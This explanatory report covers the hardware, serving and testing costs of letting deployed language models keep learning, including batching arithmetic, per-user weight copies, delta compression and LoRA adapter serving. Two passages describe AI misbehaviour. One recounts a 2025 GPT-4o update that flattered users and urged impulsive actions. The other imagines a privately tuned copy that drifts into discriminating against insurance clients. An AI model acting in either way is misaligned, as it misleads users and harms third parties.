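# Engineering and cost barriers to serving continually updated frontier models

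## What does it mean for a released model to keep learning?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code or actions by calculating with a very large set of numbers, called its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection between the processing units of a neural network. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by measuring how far the model's output falls short of what the developer wanted, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating this over a huge number of examples. The weights at the end of training determine what the model can do and how it tends to behave.

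Most developers stop adjusting a model's weights after training, then test the model, release it and run it unchanged until a successor replaces it. A released model that keeps learning would have weights that continue to change because of what happens in use. Hardware costs, software engineering, testing and safety review are all barriers to this, and how much each matters depends on who is supposed to receive the changed weights.

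### From training to service

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To answer a request, it processes the request's tokens, calculates the next token, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. Serving means running these calculations for users, usually on graphics processors (GPUs) in a data centre. Calculating each token uses the model's weights but doesn't change them, so the weights stay the same no matter how often a user corrects the model.

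Pre-training on a huge, general collection of text produces a base model, and post-training then shapes its behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how post-training worked for ChatGPT. The model first learned to imitate ideal responses written by people or other models. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it wrote responses to prompts, reward signals rated them, and training made the highly rated kind more likely. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A release is a checkpoint that has passed the developer's tests, which at OpenAI were automated test sets, hands-on sessions with in-house experts, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users.

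A developer can update a model by training an existing checkpoint further instead of starting again. Developing a leading system from scratch requires resources that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, each with new post-training, in roughly its first year, or about one every ten weeks. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a mathematical account of how these models work, describes a similar pace across the industry, with providers updating deployed models centrally every few weeks to months rather than after each interaction.

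So "frozen" describes a checkpoint better than a product. Anthropic guarantees in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model ID, the name a customer's software uses to request a model, refers to one fixed set of weights. Changed weights are released under a new ID. Behaviour can still shift slightly, because Anthropic may change the systems around the model, such as the safety classifiers or the component that routes requests. OpenAI also offers an ID whose weights can change. According to its *Chat Latest*, "chat-latest" points to the current ChatGPT model, so software that calls it can get different weights from one month to the next. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6 models instead for production use.

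That recommendation suits businesses that have tested their own software against a model, because they have good reason to want the model to stay the same. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) goes further, arguing that the main burden of learning after release is lost certification, not GPU time. Between release and retirement, a model accumulates benchmark reports, attack tests, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. The argument is most convincing for model files that other organisations download and build on. A company that hosts its own model can rerun its tests after each update, but the difficulty is how quickly it can do so and how much the tests miss.

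### Where a correction can go

A programmer at an online shop might ask a coding assistant for a function that adds up an order. If the assistant uses floating-point numbers, which cannot represent most decimal fractions exactly, she might reply that money should never be in floating point, that her company stores prices as whole cents, and that she would like fewer comments in the code. The warning about floating point applies almost everywhere, the whole-cents rule is specific to her company, and the preference for fewer comments is her own. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats this mixture as a central difficulty of learning from users, because a single reply can imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

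For the rest of the session the assistant does as she asked, because her message sits in its context window, the stretch of text that the model can take into account at once. The weights have learned nothing. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) states the difference precisely. Call the original weights $\theta_0$, a fact $f$ and a question $x$. An unchanged model with the fact in its prompt answers according to

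$$\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid f \oplus x),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability distribution over possible answers and $\oplus$ joins the two texts. The alternative is to train on facts $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ one at a time. Step $i$ starts from the weights $\theta_{i-1}$, learns a change $\Delta_i$ and arrives at $\theta_i$. The updated model then receives the question alone and answers according to

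$$\pi_{\theta_i}(\cdot \mid x).$$

Whatever the model still knows of the facts must be in $\theta_i$. The experiment goes through 20 facts and checks at each stage whether the model can still use all the earlier ones. This is harder than learning any one fact, because each update changes weights that earlier updates have already changed. The programmer could run a crude version herself by opening a new session, leaving out her message and asking for an invoice function. If the assistant has no stored note about her and still uses whole cents, its weights may have changed, or it may have guessed correctly.

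The developer could put her lessons into one model that all users share. The company behind the coding tool Cursor does this with its model Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report turning users' reactions into reward signals and shipping a tested checkpoint as often as every five hours. In such a system, the programmer's complaint is one dissatisfied reply among billions of tokens. The model has a fair chance of learning the lesson about floating point, because other users will have made the same complaint. Her company's convention will probably be lost in the average, which is desirable because the next customer may store prices differently. Serving is no harder than before, because there is still one set of weights, which the provider replaces from time to time.

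A bad update, however, reaches everyone. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. A new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of the changes that may have contributed. Automated tests had generally looked good and trial users had liked the model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began a rollback to the earlier weights, which took about 24 hours. Updates were ten weeks apart, so it was clear which version to restore. If OpenAI had been producing a checkpoint every five hours, nine or ten more would have followed during two days of monitoring, each built on the faulty one.

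The whole-cents rule fits better in a variant of the base model customised for the programmer's company. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose code often follows its own patterns. A provider would serve perhaps hundreds or thousands of these variants. It could store each one as an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a base model that all customers share. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that Google already lets customers tune its Gemini models this way. A bad update affects only one company, whose own tests may catch it. But the provider has to run more tests with each new customer, and a general test suite cannot show whether a model has the shop's pricing rule right.

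Separate weights for each user could hold all three lessons, down to the comments, and a mistake in them would spoil only one person's assistant. But this design is expensive to serve and test. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, observes that there would be at least as many models as users. Providers keep costs down by batching, or processing many users' requests together so that each read of the weights serves all of them. Requests that each need a different full set of weights can't share reads this way. If a million users each received a weekly update, and each update needed one hour of automatic tests on one server, about 6,000 servers would have to run tests around the clock. Hands-on sessions with experts, the only part of OpenAI's review that had picked up a hint of trouble in April 2025, would be impossible at that scale.

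Individual users also supply very little data. Jackson and colleagues found the signal from user reactions so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress, and they collect billions of tokens for each cycle, far more than one programmer produces. Methods that learn from the wording of a correction, and not just from a score, might need less data.

Private copies also contain a model's mistakes less completely than they seem to, because those mistakes can harm people other than the user. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, imagines a developer who takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in a general model. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent's long use of the tool gradually and unintentionally changes it until it discriminates against clients. Only that agent's copy is faulty, but it still harms the clients, and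 it is unclear whether the developer, the software company or the agent should be liable. A user could also weaken a model's safeguards on purpose. A private copy receives no feedback from other people to dilute the attempt, as a shared model would, at least if few users joined in.

Many products already offer something like per-user learning without changing the weights. Transformer explains that when Claude seems to remember a user, it is consulting a separate database of stored chat information. For the programmer, the system would save a note such as "prices in whole cents, few comments" and place it in the prompt of her next session. In the notation above, this is still $\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid f \oplus x)$, with software supplying $f$. A wrong note is easy to delete, and earlier tests of the weights remain valid because the weights haven't changed. *Learning on the Job* (2026) extends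 the approach to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, so that they learn from feedback after deployment with frozen weights. Memory can still make behaviour worse, and OpenAI saw cases in which it aggravated the flattery, though no evidence that it did so broadly. Each user's notes are also stored separately, so a note about floating point saved for one user doesn't help anyone else.

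### When learning counts as routine

Routine post-release learning means updating a model's weights often, based on experience in use, without a full new release each time. Many existing products would fit this loose definition. A stricter one requires that the developer update the weights at least weekly, that what happens in use drive the updates, that the model be near the top of current capability, and that the updates not each go through the full release process.

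Weekly updates are clearly faster than the past norm of weeks to months between updates. The condition about use rules out a model whose developer only refreshes its knowledge or redesigns its tone on a schedule. Capability matters because methods that work on small models may not work on larger ones. HOPE, Google's demonstration of a new approach to continual learning, has at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Transformer. The condition about the release process still allows testing. An update can pass through a short, automatic check and count as routine, but if it has to wait for expert sessions and a new round of safety evaluations, the review determines how often the model can be updated, and the learning is a series of small releases.

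In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. A year later, the large providers have moved only partway toward such a model. Anthropic still fixes the weights behind each model ID, including its current models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI changes models without renaming them. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 to make responses easier to read and less prone to bullet points. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a new snapshot behind "chat-latest" on 24 June, and OpenAI announced another on 7 October and promised regular updates. These notices don't indicate that the updates are weekly or that the models learn from use.

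Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* goes further, describing the large general Grok model of February 2026 as improving every week based on real-world usage. Basenor sells Tesla accessories, so it is a weak source on model training, and the article doesn't specify whether the weekly improvements involved new weights or only changes to the surrounding software.

Composer comes closest to the yardstick. Its published update cycle is five hours, far shorter than a week. User reactions drive the updates, and automatic tests take the place of a full release. However, Composer is a coding model, not a general-purpose flagship. Its makers now have the means to try something larger. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, which gave Cursor access to far more GPUs and a part in building the Grok models. Smith (2026) reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok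 Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that the coding tool itself carried the Grok name by December. Running this update cycle on a flagship Grok model would directly test whether the method works for the most capable models.

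## What would it cost to run a separate full copy of the weights for each user?

At late-2026 prices, a private copy of a model the size of Composer would cost its user about $30,000 to $55,000 a month in GPU rent. The shared version is cheap because batching splits that rent among hundreds or thousands of users.

### Why a shared model is cheap

To produce the next token for every user in a batch, a GPU fetches the weights from its memory and does arithmetic with them. Reiner Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX and used to work on Google's AI chips, explains the economics in Dwarkesh's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026). He assumes that the two jobs run side by side, so the slower one determines how long the step takes. For a dense model, in which every token uses every weight, the time is

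$$T = \max\left(\frac{bN}{W},\ \frac{2NB}{C}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $b$ the bytes per weight, $W$ the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, $B$ the number of users in the batch and $C$ the peak compute in operations per second. The factor of 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition per weight. The batch size appears only in the second term, so fetching the weights takes the same time for one user as for three hundred.

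GPUs are rented by the second, so the cost per token is proportional to $T/B$. While fetching the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, doubling the batch halves this cost. Once the arithmetic takes longer, $T/B$ stays at $2N/C$ and adding users saves nothing more. The two times are equal at a batch size of $bC/2W$, which doesn't depend on the size of the model. Pope puts this batch size at about 300 on most GPUs and says it has stayed fairly stable over several hardware generations.

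Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches. Each token passes through only a few of the experts, so the arithmetic depends on the active weights alone. But different users' tokens go to different experts, and a large batch needs nearly all of them. The GPU must then fetch the total weights, and the break-even batch becomes

$$B^* = \frac{bC}{2W}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{total}}}{N_{\text{active}}}.$$

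Pope's example is a DeepSeek model with one in eight experts active, which gives a batch size of about 2,400. The parameter counts he quotes for DeepSeek V3, 37 billion active out of 700 billion, would give about 5,700.

The table below applies these formulas to a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), such a rack reads 576 terabytes per second and performs 720 quadrillion four-bit operations per second. The calculation assumes that the rack performs half as many operations per second with one-byte weights, and that tokens are routed to experts at random.

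| Users in the batch | Rack time per token, dense model with 32 billion weights | Rack time per token, mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion weights, 32 billion active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 microseconds | 56 microseconds |
| 100 | 0.56 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Batching a hundred users together cuts the cost per token a hundredfold for the dense model but only about threefold for the mixture-of-experts model, because most of the added users need experts that the GPUs would not otherwise have fetched. With enough users, both models become about 300 times cheaper per token than they are for a lone user. Pope told Dwarkesh that not batching can make tokens a thousand times more expensive, but his simplified formula assumes that the GPUs fetch every expert even for a single user.

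Real services reach the limit with fewer users. The formulas leave out the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already read. Each conversation has its own cache, so batching doesn't help with this part. The formulas also leave out prompt processing, which requires a lot of arithmetic. Epoch AI included both for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights stored at half a byte each. Compute became the limit at about 870 simultaneous users per rack with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, and at 130 users with prompts of 25,000 tokens.

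A large provider has enough traffic to fill many of these batches, but a single user has far too little to fill one. Pope estimates that a batch of 2,000 users yields about 128,000 tokens per second, and recalls that Google's Gemini models were producing hundreds of millions per second worldwide. By that estimate, Gemini's whole traffic would be enough to run a few thousand different sets of weights at full efficiency, but not the millions needed to give each user a separate set.

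Better memory would make every model faster, but sharing one copy of the weights among users would still have an advantage. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) modelled current and near-future designs, including chips with 3D-stacked memory. In these designs, serving one copy of a large model still took hundreds of gigabytes per server, and high bandwidth was still critical to the speed each user saw.

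### The bill for one private copy

Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active per token, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. At one byte per parameter, the weights occupy 1,040 gigabytes. Each GPU in the rack above has about 186 gigabytes of memory, so six could hold the weights. Eight is more practical, because servers commonly come with eight GPUs and the KV cache also needs memory.

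The GPU in those racks is a version of Nvidia's B200, and price trackers give different rental prices for the B200. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the market in early December, gives hourly prices of $8.92 from the index provider Ornn and $6.62 from SemiAnalysis, both up over three months. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives $9.52 for 28 November. Renting eight B200s for a 730-hour month therefore costs about $52,000 at Ornn's price, and from $39,000 to $56,000 across the three prices. The newer B300 has more memory, so four are enough, and they cost about $32,000 a month at EconoTimes' listed price of $10.85 an hour.

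Chip rents may fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of chips. But even if the rent for a B300 halved, the private copy would still cost $16,000 a month.

A single user gets little text for this money. Epoch AI compared its model of serving with 111 benchmark runs and found that GPUs achieved about 30% of their stated bandwidth and lost an extra 5 milliseconds on every token. With those losses, eight B200s would generate about 150 tokens per second in one conversation, or 400 million in a month of continuous use. At the $2.50 per million output tokens that Cursor charges for the shared Composer 2.5, $52,000 buys about 21 billion tokens, roughly 50 times as many. This comparison assumes that the user never stops working and ignores charges for input, which can be large for a coding agent that keeps rereading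 files.

The cost gap between shared tokens and private copies may be widening. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions during 2026. If rents rose all year as they did in the autumn, shared tokens became cheaper while private copies became more expensive.

At an assumed round price of $0.10 per gigabyte per month, storing the 1,040 gigabytes on disk costs $104 a month, about one five-hundredth of the GPU rent. So a provider might leave each user's copy on disk and load it only when the user starts work. *DeltaZip* (Yao, Hu and Klimovic, 2023) reports experiments on a cluster whose network carries 50 gigabits per second. Moving the full copy at that speed takes 2 minutes 46 seconds, during which the eight GPUs cost about $3.30 and serve no requests.

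Suppose the programmer from the online shop works with her assistant for two hours a day. Sixty hours of GPU time a month cost about $4,300, and loading her copy of the weights five times a day adds another $500. The total is less than a tenth of the rent for a permanent copy, but still far more than the $20 starting price of a Cursor subscription. She also waits almost three minutes at the start of every session.

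### Storing only the difference

Fine-tuning, the further training that produces a customised copy of a model, usually changes each weight only slightly, so copies of the same model share most of their information. A provider can therefore keep one base model in memory and store only the difference between each user's weights and the base weights. This difference, or delta, has as many entries as the model has weights, but it compresses much better than the weights do.

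Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, reduced it to one bit per weight. For each weight matrix they calculate

$$\Delta = W_{\text{fine}} - W_{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat\Delta = \alpha \cdot \text{Sign}(\Delta),$$

where the sign records only whether a weight went up or down, and $\alpha$ is a single number for the whole matrix, initially the average size of the changes. If four weights changed by +0.003, −0.001, +0.002 and −0.002, BitDelta stores the four signs and the number 0.002. A short calibration then adjusts each $\alpha$ so that the compressed model's outputs match those of the original variant. For Llama 2-70B, a dense model with 70 billion weights, the method replaced a copy of 138 gigabytes with a delta of 9 gigabytes, a compression of about 15 times.

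Quality held up well on standard tests. The chat variant of Llama 2-70B scored 52.8 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 51.4 after compression. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 47.6 to 48.8. Smaller models sometimes lost more. The 7-billion chat variant fell from 22.7 to 20.2 on GSM8K. The calibration matters a great deal, since without it the 70-billion variant scored 41.6 on TruthfulQA, below the base model. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) confirmed this sensitivity, finding that even slight noise added to the average could degrade performance.

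These scores are weak evidence about learning from use. The uncustomised Llama 2-70B scored 52.7 on GSM8K, higher than its chat variant, so a good mathematics score after compression may come from the base model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem for several of their other tests. General tests also don't cover a narrow lesson such as the shop's whole-cents rule.

DeltaZip uses a different compression. It sets at least two of every four neighbouring entries in the delta to zero, a pattern that recent GPUs can process quickly, and stores the others at two or four bits. At two bits it shrank the delta of a 70-billion Llama 2 variant 14 times, and the scores on three benchmarks changed by less than one point. Yao and colleagues also built a serving system around these deltas. By the distributive law, a customised layer's output is

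$$(W_{\text{base}} + \Delta)X = W_{\text{base}}X + \Delta X,$$

so the GPUs can calculate the first part for all users in one batch and add each user's own part separately. In tests with 32 variants, mostly of 13-billion models, the system handled between 2 and 12 times as many requests as one that swapped whole models in and out. The gain was smallest under heavy traffic spread evenly over the variants, which is the pattern that many active users with a model each would produce.

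The cost per user of the shared base model still falls with each extra user, but the cost of the deltas doesn't. Sixteen deltas of Llama 2-70B are together larger than the base model, and in Liu and colleagues' tests of a single layer, the deltas overtook the base at only six to eight. Compression took them roughly ten minutes on six GPUs for a 70-billion-parameter model, which is acceptable for a variant that lasts a year. At a million updates a week, compression alone would occupy about 6,000 GPUs around the clock.

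Neither team tested a mixture-of-experts model or a model with more than 70 billion weights. Even if the method worked equally well on a trillion weights, it would save less than the published ratios suggest, because those ratios compare the delta with weights of two bytes each and the model in this example uses one byte per weight. A one-bit delta would occupy 130 gigabytes, an eightfold saving. It would load in 21 seconds and cost $13 a month to store, but a rack that also held the base model would have room for only about 95 deltas. At Ornn's price, each user's share of the rack would be about $4,900 a month.

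### Does batching favour small updates?

These costs suggest that the first continual learning systems companies deploy will change perhaps 1% of the parameters or less for each user, so that requests from different users can still be batched. Companies would store each user's changes alongside the shared model, much as they already store each conversation's KV cache. Methods that now change every weight could probably be adapted to change only this small fraction and work almost as well.

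The memory arithmetic closely matches the prediction. A hundredth of the example model is 10.4 gigabytes, and a rack holding the base model would have room for almost 1,200 changes of that size, enough for the batch of 870 that Epoch AI calculated for a similar model. Bandwidth is a tighter limit. If the GPUs had to read 10.4 gigabytes for each of 870 users at every step, reading the changes would take nearly nine times as long as reading the shared weights. Each user's changes would have to be closer to a thousandth of the model, unless they were in the experts, in which case each token would need only a few of them.

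But batching limits how many bytes can differ between users, not how many parameters training can change. BitDelta changes almost every weight and needs an eighth of the memory in this example, which is still too much for a full batch. A better compression method might reduce it enough.

It is less certain that small updates are enough. The usual small update is a LoRA adapter, which expresses the change to each matrix as the product of two much thinner matrices. In tests by Yao and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 34.8 on GSM8K after full training and 29.5 with LoRA. A provider also can't easily train all the weights first and then reduce the change to this form. When Liu and colleagues tried this on Llama 2-7B Chat, using as much memory as BitDelta, the GSM8K score fell from 22.7 to 11.8. These results come from small models trained on large datasets, and learning one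 user's habits may need much less capacity.

Early engineering went in the predicted direction, though partly for another reason. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, argued for merging very small LoRA updates almost continuously into a model on the GPUs serving it, so that corrections would take effect immediately, as they do in a prompt. However, it was no longer sure that LoRA was the right approach.

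The argument also applies only when users receive different weights. Cursor can change every parameter of its shared Composer model and still batch all users' requests together, so the first routine learning from use has avoided the limit that batching was expected to impose. The prediction is still reasonable for personal learning, and for customers who don't want their competitors to use a model that has learned from their confidential work.

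The one exception for private weights is a user with many agents working on the same problem. The agents could share a full copy that changes for all of them at once, and their requests would fill the batch. Epoch AI's calculation suggests that about 130 agents would be enough if each prompt were 25,000 tokens long. Eight B200s cost $71 an hour at Ornn's price, or about 55 cents an hour for each of the 130 agents.

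This exception may apply more widely than it seems, because a company can fill a batch in the same way. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple allows some software engineers up to $300 of tokens a day. Eight engineers who spent the full allowance every working day would use about $53,000 a month, roughly the rent of the private copy. A large engineering department could therefore afford its own full set of weights, provided its people and agents kept the GPUs busy.

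## How can many customised models share one base model?

Customers with too few requests to fill a batch can share a base model if their changes to it are small enough. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual method, freezes the base model and trains only an adapter.

### The arithmetic of an adapter

A layer of the base model multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and adds a second path:

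$$h = Wx + BAx.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, where $r$ is the adapter's rank. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers and $B$ expands them to an output of length $d$, so the adapter can respond to only $r$ features of the input at each matrix.

A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 has 67,108,864 weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together have 262,144, or 0.39% as many. *ForkKV* (Wang, Ren and Gui, 2026) puts a rank-16 adapter for the whole of Llama 3.1 70B at about 400 megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the base model. About 350 such adapters take up as much memory as the base model, compared with 16 variants stored as BitDelta's one-bit deltas.

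There are two ways to serve an adapter. Merged serving adds $BA$ to $W$ once and runs the result as an ordinary model. This adds no computation per token, but that copy of the weights can then serve only one variant. Unmerged serving, like DeltaZip, calculates the variant's own part, here $BAx$, separately from $Wx$ for every token, so requests for different variants can share the calculation of $Wx$. In the example, this adds 262,144 multiplications to the 67 million for $Wx$.

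The better choice depends on the traffic. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on one GPU in *S-LoRA*. Merging was faster with one adapter but slower with more than two, because switching adapters left the GPU partly idle. A variant with enough requests to fill batches by itself is therefore worth merging, while the rest are cheaper to serve unmerged.

Memory traffic limits unmerged serving more tightly than the extra multiplications do. In the example, 256 adapters together contain as many weights as $W$, so serving a batch of 256 users with an adapter each would require reading twice as many weights per step as serving 256 users of the base model.

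### A mixed batch, step by step

Suppose the programmer's online shop has its own adapter, trained on the company's code. Her request reaches the server with the adapter's name attached, along with requests from other companies that use other adapters. *Punica*, by Chen, Ye and colleagues, describes one of the first systems built to handle this mix of requests. It appeared in late 2023, at about the same time as S-LoRA.

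Punica's scheduler sends a user's request to the GPU with the most requests in progress, among those that have fewer than 32 and enough free memory for the new request's KV cache. Filling the busy GPUs first leaves others idle, so the provider can stop renting them.

If the shop's adapter isn't in that GPU's memory, the server copies it there from main memory. This takes about 2 milliseconds, while generating one token for the batch takes about 30. The GPU keeps processing the other requests meanwhile, and hers joins the batch at the next token.

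In each layer, the GPU stacks the inputs of all the requests and multiplies them by $W$ in one operation. The adapters are harder to batch because the requests need different matrices. Handling the adapters one after another leaves most of the GPU idle, and copying their matrices into one block first wastes memory bandwidth. Punica introduced a new kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, to avoid both problems. The server sorts the batch so that requests for the same adapter are next to each other. The kernel then gives each group to a different part of the GPU, which reads that group's matrix from wherever it is stored. It runs once to multiply by $A$ and once to multiply by $B$. For a batch with two requests from the shop and one from a bank, the GPU multiplies all three inputs by $W$ together, and applies the shop's adapter to two of them in one pass and the bank's adapter to the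 third in another.

When an answer is complete, its request leaves the batch. The server can keep the adapter in GPU memory in case another request needs it. When space runs short, the server usually evicts the adapter that has gone unused the longest. KV caches grow as answers get longer. If they fill the memory, Punica moves the GPU's newest request to another GPU, which rebuilds the cache by processing the text again.

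Chen and colleagues tested Punica on Llama 2 models with four patterns of use, ranging from a different adapter for every request to the same adapter for all. On the 70-billion-parameter model, spread over eight GPUs, Punica produced 441 to 446 tokens per second under every pattern. In their comparison, vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for serving language models, reached 457 tokens per second with one model but only 21 to 25 with several.

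Punica's headline claim of 12 times the throughput comes from comparisons like this one. The speedup mostly reflects batching, since vLLM had no adapter support at the time and could batch only requests for the same variant. The gap between 441 and 457 is more informative, because it shows that serving with adapters was at most 4% slower than serving the plain base model. But batches held at most 32 requests, so even when each used a different adapter, the adapters added only about an eighth to the weights the GPUs had to read.

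To save GPU memory, S-LoRA keeps every adapter in the server's main memory and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch needs. It also checks the queue to fetch the next adapters early. Constantly loading and removing adapters of different ranks and KV caches of different lengths can leave gaps in GPU memory that are too small to use. Sheng and colleagues noticed that adapters and caches are both made of rows of the same length. The cache for 16 tokens has 16 rows, and so does a rank-16 adapter matrix. S-LoRA therefore divides the free memory into pages of one row each and uses any free page for either an adapter or a cache.

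On one 80-gigabyte GPU with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and rank-8 adapters, S-LoRA handled 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. A version of vLLM that ran a separate merged copy of the model for each adapter handled 2.04 with 5 adapters and ran out of memory with 100.

Throughput barely fell because the number of adapters in use at any moment hardly changed. The 2,000 adapters were stored in main memory, and GPU memory limited the number of requests, and therefore adapters, in the running batch. The result shows that one GPU can serve requests from a catalogue of thousands of adapters, but not that thousands of people could use their own adapters on it at the same moment.

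### Fitting more adapters on fewer machines

When the adapters in demand no longer fit in GPU memory, the server spends more and more time loading them. Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Compress then Serve*, reduced this traffic by compressing many adapters together. They approximate each one as

$$B_iA_i \approx U\Sigma_iV^\top,$$

where a whole group of adapters shares $U$ and $V$, and only the small square matrix $\Sigma_i$ belongs to adapter $i$. With a shared rank of 16, $\Sigma_i$ has 256 numbers, compared with 262,144 for the original adapter in the example above. The $U$ and $V$ of each group take up as much room as one ordinary adapter. At 25 groups, roughly the setting the team used for its largest collection, 1,000 adapters would fit in the space of 26.

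The team trained 1,000 adapters for Mistral 7B, each on a different language task, and found compression settings that kept at least 99% of the adapters' performance, even though the compressed matrices had relative errors of around 60%. Compression keeps what the adapters in a group have in common, and a little averaging between related tasks seems to do no harm. The same property makes compression risky for learning from individual customers. Few other adapters share a change like the shop's whole-cents rule, and the team's mathematical analysis shows that adapters unlike one another are the hardest to reconstruct.

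With 1,024 adapters, the compressed system handled about 1.6 times as many requests as vLLM, which by then had its own adapter support. It kept 80% of the speed of serving one adapter. However, the speed test favoured compression because each answer was only ten tokens long, which made loading a large share of the work, and the GPU could use only 40% of its memory. New adapters also run uncompressed until a background job includes them in a group, and this job would have to run repeatedly if every customer's adapter changed weekly.

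Better scheduling can hide some of the loading time. According to *LoRazor* (2026), dLoRA switches between merged and unmerged serving as it runs, Toppings uses the server's CPU to start reading a prompt while the adapter loads, and Chameleon caches adapters and takes them into account when it orders requests. LoRazor's own method stops applying an adapter partway through an answer. This frees capacity for other requests, but the base model then writes the rest of the answer.

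A provider with more than one server also has to decide which server each adapter should go on. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that adapters of different sizes interfere with each other. When a 7-billion-parameter Llama model served a rank-8 and a rank-128 adapter together, the 95th-percentile wait for a first token was 84% longer for rank-8 requests than on a server that handled only rank-8 requests. The largest rank in the batch determines how the kernels run, so customers with large adapters slow down those with small ones.

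LoRAServe, a system by Jaiswal and colleagues, estimates the demand for each adapter, groups adapters of similar rank on the same servers and spreads the busiest ones over several servers. Each server stores only the adapters assigned to it. If it needs another, it fetches a copy from another server's memory over a fast network, which took about as long as loading from its own main memory. LoRAServe handled up to twice as much traffic as S-LoRA and up to 20% more than Toppings at the same response-time target. The test requests came from a real service but used only five adapters. The researchers relabelled them to imitate 50, 100 and 200 adapters, so the pattern of demand was partly invented.

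### Why adapters cannot simply share a KV cache

Sharing the base weights doesn't mean that variants can share the results of reading a text. For every token, each layer calculates a key and a value, two lists of numbers that later tokens consult, and the KV cache stores them. When an adapter changes the matrix that produces the keys, the key for a token becomes

$$k_i = (W_K + B_iA_i)x,$$

so two adapters produce different keys from the same word. Leaving the key and value matrices unadapted doesn't solve the problem. The input $x$ comes from the layer below, and an adapter there has already changed it. Only in the first layer do all variants receive the same $x$. For this reason, as Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, explain, vLLM labels each block of an adapter's cache with the adapter's identity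 and doesn't reuse it for another.

A user who stays with one adapter can still reuse the cache from earlier in the conversation. But when many variants use the same text, such as a product's standing instructions or a company's codebase, the server has to process and store it once per adapter, rather than once for everyone as with a shared model. For Llama 3 8B, the cache for a 32,000-token text takes 4 gigabytes, so 16 agents with different adapters need 64 gigabytes to work on the same text. In tests by Wang and colleagues, throughput fell by about 90% as the number of simultaneous workflows, each with its own adapters, rose from one to eight.

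Learning after release adds to the problem. After each adapter update, the server must either process the text again or reuse a cache that no longer matches the weights. *Macaron-V1* (2026), a continual learning system that switches between several specialist adapters, has a similar limitation because each switch invalidates the adapter-specific part of the cache.

The simplest workaround is to ignore the mismatch and let adapters reuse the base model's cache. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, tried this with two adapters on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With 8,000 tokens of context, the wait for the first token fell from 486 to 30 milliseconds. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, which used shorter prompts, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 49.8%. A second training run of the same adapter lost only 0.8 points, so the size of the penalty is uncertain. The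 loss can be much larger, as when Wang and colleagues made agents share a whole cache and accuracy on a tool-use benchmark fell by 21%.

ForkKV shares only part of the cache. It stores $W_Kx$ once for all adapters and the much shorter $A_ix$ for each one. When the model needs the full key, ForkKV multiplies $A_ix$ by $B_i$ and adds the result to $W_Kx$. Values work the same way. The 16 agents need about 5 gigabytes in total. The result is still approximate, because $x$ should differ slightly between variants after the first layer, but accuracy on the same benchmark fell by only 1.6%. Throughput was up to three times that of existing systems.

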